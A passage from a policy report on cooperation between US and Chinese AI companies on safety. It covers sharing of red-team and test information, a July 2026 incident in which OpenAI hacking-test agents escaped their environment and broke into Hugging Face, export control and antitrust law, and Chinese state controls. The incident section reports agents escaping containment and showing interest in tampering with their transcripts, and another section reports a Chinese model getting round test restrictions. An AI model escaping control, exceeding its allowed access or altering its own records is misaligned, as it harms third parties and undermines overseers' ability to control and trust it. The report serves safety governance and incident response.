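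| Safety methods that add little usefulness | Detecting unusual behaviour; stopping models from seeking power; preventing failures when several AI systems interact | Details of the models that use them |
| Red-teaming | How to organise a team and structure its work | Successful attack prompts; specialist knowledge of dangerous subjects |
| Tests for evading human control | Good testing practice | Techniques that would also make agents more capable |
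| Tests for hacking or weapons abilities | That a company runs them, and perhaps their general design | Tasks, answers and elicitation techniques |
| Security of model weights | General standards | How a particular company protects its weights |

Singer proposes most of the limits on what to share about red-teaming. He wants the two countries to discuss how best to structure red teams, but not how their testers try to make models disclose sensitive data. Someone could use a prompt that succeeds to attack the model before the developer had fixed the weakness. He would also withhold the specialist knowledge that testers feed into models in subjects such as biology. Singer was writing about talks between governments, and suggested that officials work closely with developers to avoid revealing secrets by accident. Engineers meeting without officials would have to apply the same limits themselves.

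Bucknall and colleagues also concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols than on tests of models. Protocols mostly record what all the participants already know, so people working on them have less to leak. But states and companies often use standards to promote their own interests. The researchers also favoured work on verification, the technical methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Because one side could secretly build a weakness into a jointly developed verification tool and later use it to cheat, they suggested developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

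RAND considers incident reporting and risk management safer subjects than technical research. Americans might also learn from discussing incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of it.

Tests of whether a model can evade human control now look riskier to share than they did in 2024. Guest and Williams thought then that a company could share them more safely than tests for offensive abilities such as hacking, because a rival could use a better hacking model against the United States but would gain little from a model that escaped its own operators. They already suspected that tests for evading control might help developers build better agents, and agents have since become a major product. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also hacked their way out of their test environment, so a realistic test of whether a model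 can escape may also be a hacking test.

American developers have worked out some rules for sharing sensitive material among themselves. Frontier Model Forum (2025) proposed sorting information about biological tests into three tiers: what the public can see, what only trusted experts should see, and what a company should keep private. The Forum's separate sharing agreement lets members use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving a model's defences or its safety tests. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged information about security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member frontier developers, but it has not said whether any could be Chinese.

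The tiers would probably work better in an exchange with Chinese companies than the rule on permitted use would. A developer cannot see what a foreign competitor trains its models on, so it would rarely discover a breach of that rule. It would be safer assuming that the recipient might use anything it receives for any purpose. It could then send Chinese companies mostly information from the public tier, plus a few urgent facts that it would publish soon anyway.

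### Which topics look feasible

Discussing a safe topic may still produce no progress. In his September 2026 survey, Kimmel asked former US officials and Track 2 participants to rate each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a dialogue between governments would make meaningful progress, and again on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The dialogue participants and the former officials broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable, though the participants considered the topics more urgent. They disagreed mainly about feasibility. The former officials gave better than even odds only to cooperation on nuclear risk and on fixing open-source software. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the software topic, but that it would need close cooperation.

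Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel says the first three succeeded because experts can discuss these threats technically and the two governments' interests generally align. But technical detail is most dangerous in these subjects. A discussion of biosecurity controls could cover when a model should refuse a request and who should have access to a less restricted version. It should not include the questions that got past the refusals or the correct answers to them.

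The results can suggest topics but are too weak to rank them. With only seven former officials, one person changing a rating from 4 to 2 would lower the average by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The officials' two favourite topics only just passed even odds, so one or two different answers could have changed the list. Kimmel surveyed mainly his own contacts, and people who have spent years on talks with China may be more likely than most to see value in them. He did not survey former Chinese officials as a separate group, so the survey cannot show which topics Beijing would find feasible.

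The former officials' caution is understandable. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues unrelated to her trip. But the survey covered government talks, so its feasibility ratings may not apply to companies. Developers have little to contribute on nuclear command, for example, but they could exchange lessons about security testing without waiting for a summit.

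### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what a company might need to tell foreign competitors in an emergency. OpenAI researchers were testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. Some agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

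Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not yet know which model. Hugging Face also said that it had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public and had reported the incident to the police. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

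When American safeguards blocked its requests, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Staff ran it on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* said the model mostly helped with the investigation afterwards, and said there was no evidence that it had stopped the agents in real time. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later described a larger role for the model to the UN Security Council.

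This was a kind of US-Chinese cooperation without conversation. Z.ai learned nothing about the attack from Hugging Face's use of its model, because the attacker's data and the stolen passwords stayed on Hugging Face's computers. American and Chinese developers could discuss how to let genuine defenders past a model's safeguards, but they would have to avoid explaining how an attacker could pose as one. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the analyst Shrenik Kothari argued for controlled access to stronger abilities rather than simply removing the safeguards. OpenAI soon gave Hugging Face such access.

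Other developers had a more urgent interest in the incident. Several companies run similar hacking tests, so any of them might have had the same weakness. Until 21 July, they could not tell from the public statements that the attack had started in a developer's own safety test. A private warning could have told them earlier, as soon as OpenAI had made the connection. To be useful to a company in another country, it would have needed to contain:

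- what had happened and when, and whether the agents were still active
- that the agents had escaped during a hacking test with reduced safeguards
- whether the public could already use any of the models involved
- what kind of protection had failed, so that recipients could check their own
- signs of intrusion that recipients could look for in their systems
- what recipients should do at once, such as pausing similar tests
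- which statements were confirmed, which were suspicions and what remained unknown
- whom to contact and when to expect an update

After the incident, Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, also asked for disclosures that clearly separate confirmed facts, speculation and claims that lack evidence. The agents' own records were one source of uncertainty. According to ChinaTalk, the evaluator METR found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. A company relying on such records should say whether it has checked them against records the agents could not change.

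A warning from OpenAI to foreign developers could have left out details they did not need, including instructions for exploiting the software flaws, the prompts used in the test, Hugging Face's data and passwords, and the unreleased model's design and test scores. OpenAI's public statement revealed that this model existed and was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the kind of disclosure that worries Guest and Williams. The warning could have said only that the test included unreleased models. Elmgren and Koh would also exclude attribution and intelligence from their proposed government channel, and companies would be wise to do the same. Elmgren and Koh suggest the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents as one basis for a shared form, which companies could adapt.

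Before OpenAI sent such a message, its security team would have to check the facts, and its lawyers and senior managers would have to approve it. Hugging Face should have a say over anything that concerned its systems, and the maker of the flawed software would need time to prepare a fix before details spread. Because Hugging Face had gone to the police, investigators might also ask for some facts to stay secret. OpenAI would probably want to consult US officials before writing privately to Chinese companies, even about facts it could publish. It would also have to assume that Chinese officials might read the message.

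These approvals could take longer than the five days that the warning might have saved. A company could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on a short form with its lawyers and officials in advance, then sending a first notice before it understood the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished investigation lead to unreliable reports, so the explanation should follow separately. Companies could use the same form for near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment but harmed nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)*, which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats near misses and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. Anonymity would be difficult among frontier developers because there are so few that the details of an incident could easily identify the sender.

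Publishing the warning would be simpler than sending it privately and avoid the suspicion that an American company was secretly helping Chinese competitors. It would also reach every company that might be at risk. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own investigation. Both reports also appeared in Chinese. A private channel would therefore be most useful in the first few days, when other developers need to check their systems but a public description of the weakness could help attackers.

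## What do US law and policy allow American AI companies to do?

An American AI company may lawfully discuss much of its safety work with a Chinese one. Export controls mainly restrict unpublished technical information, and they become far stricter when the Chinese company is on the Entity List. Antitrust law mainly endangers companies that agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Neither export controls nor antitrust law would have stopped OpenAI from publishing a warning about the Hugging Face break-in. Political risks are harder to plan for because the government can hurt a company that has broken no law.

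### When a conversation is an export

The US Commerce Department controls exports of technology as well as goods. Technology broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company releases technology when a foreign person learns it in a spoken or written exchange, or by inspecting something that reveals it. Even if an OpenAI engineer explains a controlled method to a Chinese visitor in San Francisco, the regulations treat the conversation as an export to China.

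The regulations cover far more information than needs a licence. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and classifies everything else it regulates as EAR99. Companies can usually send EAR99 information to China without a licence. Much of what developers know about testing a chatbot is probably EAR99 information, though material on encryption or hacking needs closer checking because the control list covers some of it. A company that is unsure can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion.

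The most useful exclusion from the regulations is for published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a method on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public counts as publication. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer if they intend to publish it. A similar exclusion covers fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. The regulations also don't cover facts that are not technology in the legal sense, such as which executive can delay a release.

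These rules make confidential talks riskier than public ones. Once a company decides to keep a research result proprietary, the regulations can cover that result again. People speak more freely in private, but a promise to keep an engineer's unpublished method secret removes the easiest legal ground for sharing it. The simplest solution is often to publish the method first and then discuss what was published.

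Some restrictions remain even after information is published. Separate rules limit the support Americans may give to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to certain foreign military intelligence users. The State and Energy departments also control some information about weapons and nuclear materials. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon therefore needs more legal review than a test of whether it obeys instructions to stop.

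A separate exclusion for standards work lets companies share some unpublished technology while they develop, revise or apply a standard. The technology must be classified as EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or fall into one of a few listed categories, mostly related to encryption. The standard must also be public, or the participants must intend to publish it. Siddiqui and colleagues credit the Biden administration with creating exemptions that let American companies work on standards with Chinese entities.

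This exclusion could protect projects like the World Digital Technology Academy's security standards, because engineers from both countries worked on texts that the academy published. An American developer could contribute an unpublished way of measuring jailbreaks to such a draft if the method met the technical condition. The exclusion would not cover a private exchange with Alibaba just because the developer called it standards work.

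### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The department said that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu disputed the decision.

Exporters need a licence to send a company on the Entity List anything covered by the export regulations, and the Commerce Department starts from a "presumption of denial". Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* describes these usual terms, which the department applied to seven companies in November 2026. EAR99 information, which can normally go to China without a licence, would therefore need one, and the department would probably refuse it. The exclusions for published information and standards still apply, because they take information outside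 the regulations.

Suppose Z.ai asks an American developer how it tests whether an agent can escape from an isolated computer system. The developer could send its published research and explain who reviews the results. It could probably explain an unpublished EAR99 method to Moonshot, but it would need a licence to explain it to Z.ai. If the developer published the method, its engineers could immediately discuss it with Z.ai. They would have to be careful with follow-up questions, though, because an answer could easily include an unpublished detail.

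The restrictions also limit what American engineers can share more than what they can hear. Z.ai, for example, could describe its own Chinese-developed tests to an American company without exporting anything from the United States. The US government may prefer this imbalance, but Chinese experts have asked for reciprocal exchanges, and a company that only answers questions would soon lose interest.

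Z.ai still did safety work after the listing, such as the staged release of GLM-5.3. But the listing made it one of the hardest Chinese developers for an American company to work with, even though it was the first of them to join an international safety commitment. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that signing such a commitment would not protect them from American sanctions.

### Who else is listed or at risk

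An interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. An American developer planning a year of technical exchanges with DeepSeek would have to allow for the possibility that it is blacklisted before they end.

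On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List over a suspected risk of chip smuggling. This may be the first time the United States has listed part of Alibaba, according to the Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing does not cover Alibaba itself, so an American engineer could still talk to its Qwen team under the ordinary rules.

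A rule issued in September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. The government suspended the rule that November, until 9 November 2026. A developer would therefore need to check who owns its Chinese partner and whether the suspension is still in force.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". In June 2026 it added Alibaba to the list (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*) and also accused Baidu of supporting the Chinese military. Alibaba sued, and in late October a federal judge blocked certain restrictions on the company, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The list does not make a technical conversation an export that needs a licence, but a company that sells to the Pentagon might still avoid a listed partner.

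Some older listings also affect AI. The Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and the speech-technology company iFlytek that October. Huawei signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, and iFlytek supplied a reviewer for one of the World Digital Technology Academy's standards. This is further evidence that companies can work on public standards alongside a listed company.

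Moonshot does not appear to be on the Entity List, but it could face sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and the distillation accusations that followed, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Treasury sanctions could hinder dialogue more than an Entity List entry, because they can forbid almost all dealings with a company. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill described in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), would require the executive branch to identify the foreign companies behind large-scale distillation.

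### Why a joint pause is legally risky

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also covers trade with foreign nations, so it can apply to an agreement with a Chinese company. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons.

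A joint pause could easily look like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that such a pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Customers would have a real complaint, because an agreement between DeepSeek and Anthropic, for example, to delay new models would weaken the competition that keeps prices down. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about a fifth as much per output token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

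Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a pause triggered by a dangerous test result, since an AI catastrophe could harm many people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm.

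The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. They resume once somebody has investigated the problem and the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

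Developers that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little antitrust risk, because they have made no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could find the contract illegal per se. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

A developer can rely on a rival's pause only if the rival has made a firm commitment, somebody can verify it, and breaking it has consequences. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The Seoul Commitments mostly avoid this problem because each company publishes its own thresholds and decides alone when a model has crossed them. American and Chinese developers could publish matching thresholds in the same way, but neither could be sure that the other would stick to them.

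### What safety information competitors can share

Sharing safety findings is much less risky because it need not limit what anyone produces. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the same reasoning applies to reports about AI incidents, model weaknesses and malicious use, but less clearly to information about release timing, training investment and the pace of development.

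Unfortunately, a rival's release plans are often what a developer most wants to know before it slows down. Companies could avoid some of the legal risk by discussing which kinds of test result would worry them, but not release dates or decisions about particular models. They could also invite a lawyer to the meeting and publish a summary afterwards.

American companies already cooperate to some extent under existing law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that antitrust fears may explain this limit, but ordinary secrecy explains it at least as well. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been discussing safety with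 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, has called antitrust fears a central factor in deterring such work. That seems right for coordinated delays but exaggerated for technical findings, since the three companies described their talks so openly. The fear became more reasonable later that month, when a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The lawsuit is weak evidence of an illegal agreement, but it shows that private plaintiffs can sue even when the government does not.

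### Guidance and proposed exemptions

Existing law gives joint safety work only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. Neither law was written to address AI models that escape their developer's control or help someone make a pathogen.

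Companies also lost guidance in December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

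Officials have since been open to safety talks but unenthusiastic about exemptions. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September his successor, Stanley Woodward, suggested that existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was considering new guidance.

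Ferguson was more suspicious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

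A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would view a specific plan. An American developer could request one for a proposed exchange with DeepSeek, describing who would attend and which subjects they would avoid. A favourable letter would be valuable, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, or settle any question about export controls.

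Two proposals in Congress would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed by Senators Schiff and Banks in July 2026, would give antitrust protection to companies that share information about serious AI risks, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and threats from foreign adversaries. A related House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, is more relevant to a joint pause because it would also protect some coordinated strategies to reduce risks through delay.

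According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and even if enacted, it would probably do little for dialogue with China. The House text refers to "non-Federal entities", which could include a Chinese company, but supporters have promoted the legislation partly as a way for American companies to resist Chinese distillation and theft.

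Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance is probably the better course for contacts with China, because the agencies could quickly confirm that incident warnings and joint safety tests are acceptable, then revise the guidance as they learned which exchanges were useful. A joint pause would need more than guidance. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

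### Political constraints

The administration rejects the kind of international rules that company dialogue might support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", dpa-AFX reported. He also saw no reason to pause AI development. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using a technological monopoly to seek dominance, and called for more cooperation and open-source AI.

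An American developer can still discuss safety with a Chinese company under this policy, particularly now that the two governments have agreed to hold their own dialogue. But the developer would be wise to present the talks as a way to prevent accidents, because calling them the first step towards a global regulator would invite opposition from the White House, which also rejected the slowdown call in September.

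Many in Congress see Chinese models mainly as a security threat. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and shaping answers to suit the Communist Party. Some of these concerns apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its open weights, which users can run on their own computers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act nevertheless bars the Defense Department and its contractors from using DeepSeek's systems, though waivers are possible for research and evaluation. An American contractor might need legal advice before testing a DeepSeek model in a joint project.

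Government contracts give Washington a simple way to punish a developer. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. There is no sign that either action was about contact with Chinese companies, but another developer could easily conclude that angering the administration would hurt its business. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company that fears such a penalty needs to be more certain that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

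Individual researchers also have reasons to avoid these conversations. Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some worry a technical discussion could make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She suggested meeting online or in third countries. Visas might be easier to get for a third country, but US export controls would still apply to what an American engineer said there.

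### The case for the restrictions

Defenders of export controls believe that the United States is in a contest with a military rival and should not help it catch up. Senator Jim Banks, defending limits on chip exports, said that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The argument also applies to technical knowledge, which is easier to share than a chip. A testing technique can spread through a whole company after one meeting, and the government cannot take the technique back if the company later works for the Chinese military.

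This reasoning also explains why the Commerce Department lists companies it considers risky without waiting for proof of a crime. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times objected that this approach makes it hard for businesses to know what is allowed. The objection is fair, but a government that waited for proof might act too late to stop the technology from being transferred. The argument for acting early is strongest for elicitation techniques and hacking tests, which could improve a Chinese model. It is weaker for a warning that helps Z.ai prevent an accident, especially since the accident could also harm Americans.

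Defenders of antitrust law worry that AI companies in their own country will use safety as a reason to avoid competition, as other industries often have. The large AI developers would gain if safety rules kept smaller rivals out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". A pact between the largest American and Chinese developers could be worse for smaller companies than a purely American one, because customers would have fewer alternatives. This is a good reason to let governments decide when a pause is necessary, while leaving companies free to exchange warnings and test methods.

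### Which exchanges are lawful

The table sorts typical exchanges by their likely legal status, assuming the information is unclassified, does not help with weapons, and goes to a company not under Treasury sanctions.

| Exchange | Developer not on the Entity List | Listed developer, such as Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and safety frameworks | Permitted | Permitted |
| How a company approves releases, without technical details or dates | Permitted | Permitted |
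| Technical contributions to a public standard | Permitted if the technology qualifies for the exclusion | Permitted on the same condition |
| Incident warning that the sender has published | Permitted | Permitted |
| Private incident warning | Basic facts permitted; technical details need legal clearance | Basic facts permitted; technical details probably need a licence |
| Private test results | Need legal clearance, especially for unreleased models | Need legal clearance; unpublished methods need a licence |
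| Future release dates or training plans | Need antitrust clearance; likely unlawful if used to coordinate | Same, and technical details may also need a licence |
| A company's independent decision to pause | Permitted | Permitted |
| Joint pause or agreed release date | Likely unlawful unless a law requires or exempts it | Likely unlawful unless a law requires or exempts it |

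## How independently can Chinese AI companies speak?

Chinese AI companies need permission for some contacts with foreigners, but they do more than repeat what officials say. Chinese controls can stop an engineer from travelling to a meeting at all, whereas American law mostly limits what an engineer may tell a Chinese company. But the Chinese state has written more openly about AI escaping human control than most heads of Chinese AI companies have, and Chinese researchers now publish unflattering test results for Chinese models.

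### Ties to the state

The industry ministry oversees both AIIA and CAICT, the two bodies behind the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Singer argued that the ministry's support gave the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives typically follow government priorities. But the internet regulator, the CAC, oversees model registration, so a company that pleases the industry ministry can still have trouble with the CAC.

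Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Releasing only a model's weights may not count as offering a service to the public, so this power may not apply to companies that do only that. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators a right to stay inside American developers while they train models, but no outside evaluator has this right at a Chinese developer.

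The state also funds AI companies, some more than others. Singer noted a government AI investment fund of $8.2 billion in January 2025. Tang Jie founded Zhipu with state backing and told staff in a 2026 memo that its founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled his company through his own holdings in 2025, but Premier Li Qiang had still invited him to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

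The Communist Party also operates inside private companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide what the organisation needs. Whereas the Party committee in a state-owned firm takes part in major decisions, the Party organisation's formal role in a private firm is to guide the company and check that it obeys the law. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence it has in practice.

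### What staff may say, and where they may go

Chinese law does not ban technical talks with foreigners, but speakers can find it hard to know in advance what they may reveal. The state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence. Since 2023 the anti-espionage law has also covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. Under the data security rules, a company needs a government assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. These three sets of rules could make a cautious lawyer hesitate to let a company share how capable its model is at hacking.

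China's rules on security flaws limit what companies can share in incident warnings. Since 2021, companies have had to tell the industry ministry about a security flaw in their products within two days of learning of it. People who find a flaw may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Suppose that Moonshot's agents escaped from a test through a flaw in another company's software, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Moonshot could tell the software's maker, but giving OpenAI the technical details before publication would probably break the rules. Moonshot might still be able to say that an escape had happened and that others should pause similar tests.

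The Chinese rules on flaws, like American export controls, make it easier for a company to receive warnings than to send them. In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, described how it had used AI tools to build an attack that could take over an account on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, within seconds. Calif had told Tencent first. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Calif's staff found Tencent's engineers responsive and said they fixed the problems quickly. Calif does not build frontier models, and Tencent had an interest in protecting more than a billion users. But the episode shows that an American firm can send a serious technical warning to a large Chinese company and get a useful response without waiting for diplomats.

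Meeting in person has become harder. Government agencies now require some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, as The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026. Officials decide who needs approval by people's importance to the country, not by seniority alone. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. In 2025, officials told leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but stopped short of banning it.

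China tightened its travel controls in September. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reported that new rules also allow exit bans on people accused of threatening industrial or technological security or breaking technology export rules. An engineer who said too much to a foreign competitor could therefore be barred from leaving China. Chinese authorities had reportedly already barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China during an investigation into the company's sale to Meta.

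The exit-ban rules are public, but the approval system is known only through unnamed people, who could not say how many staff it covers. Staff can still travel if they get permission, and companies can talk online or receive visitors, as several did during the tour by foreign experts in May. The restrictions may help explain why Concordia AI went to OpenAI's headquarters in October while no Chinese developer is known to have done so.

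### What company leaders have said

The heads of China's leading developers have rarely said in public that AI systems could deceive people, evade control or cause a catastrophe, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Reuters also reported that they stayed largely silent as the American debate grew in September 2026.

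State pressure only partly explains why Chinese AI companies keep quiet about risks. President Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", so an executive who raised loss of control would hardly have been contradicting him. Companies also have commercial reasons for silence. Experts cited by DIGITIMES said that Beijing's vigilance about AI leads companies to be discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, added that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. Chinese companies may not see a similar benefit.

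Some leaders may also think the danger is far off. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, rightly called this unhelpful. Chinese models already show some of the worrying behaviour. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

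Most of the exceptions to the silence come from DeepSeek. At a state-organised conference in November 2025, its researcher Chen Deli said that technology companies should act as "whistleblowers" and warn society about the risks of AI, according to Mint's *DeepSeek researcher highlights ‘massive’ problem for society*. This is only a partial exception, because he was talking mainly about job losses. A later paper co-written by Liang goes further and calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

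DeepSeek staff also sometimes speak for themselves. In September the engineer Liu Shengyu wrote in a personal blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and affordable, and compared Anthropic reaching artificial general intelligence first to Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb first (NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*). The post is weak evidence of independence, because Chinese officials also warn against an American monopoly. But it suggests that engineers would speak more bluntly in a meeting than diplomats would.

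The clearest exception came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company had no public safety framework a year earlier. DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to release the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before releasing weights, it will compare the model with the strongest open model available and leading closed ones. The policy also refers to the red lines that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory drew up.

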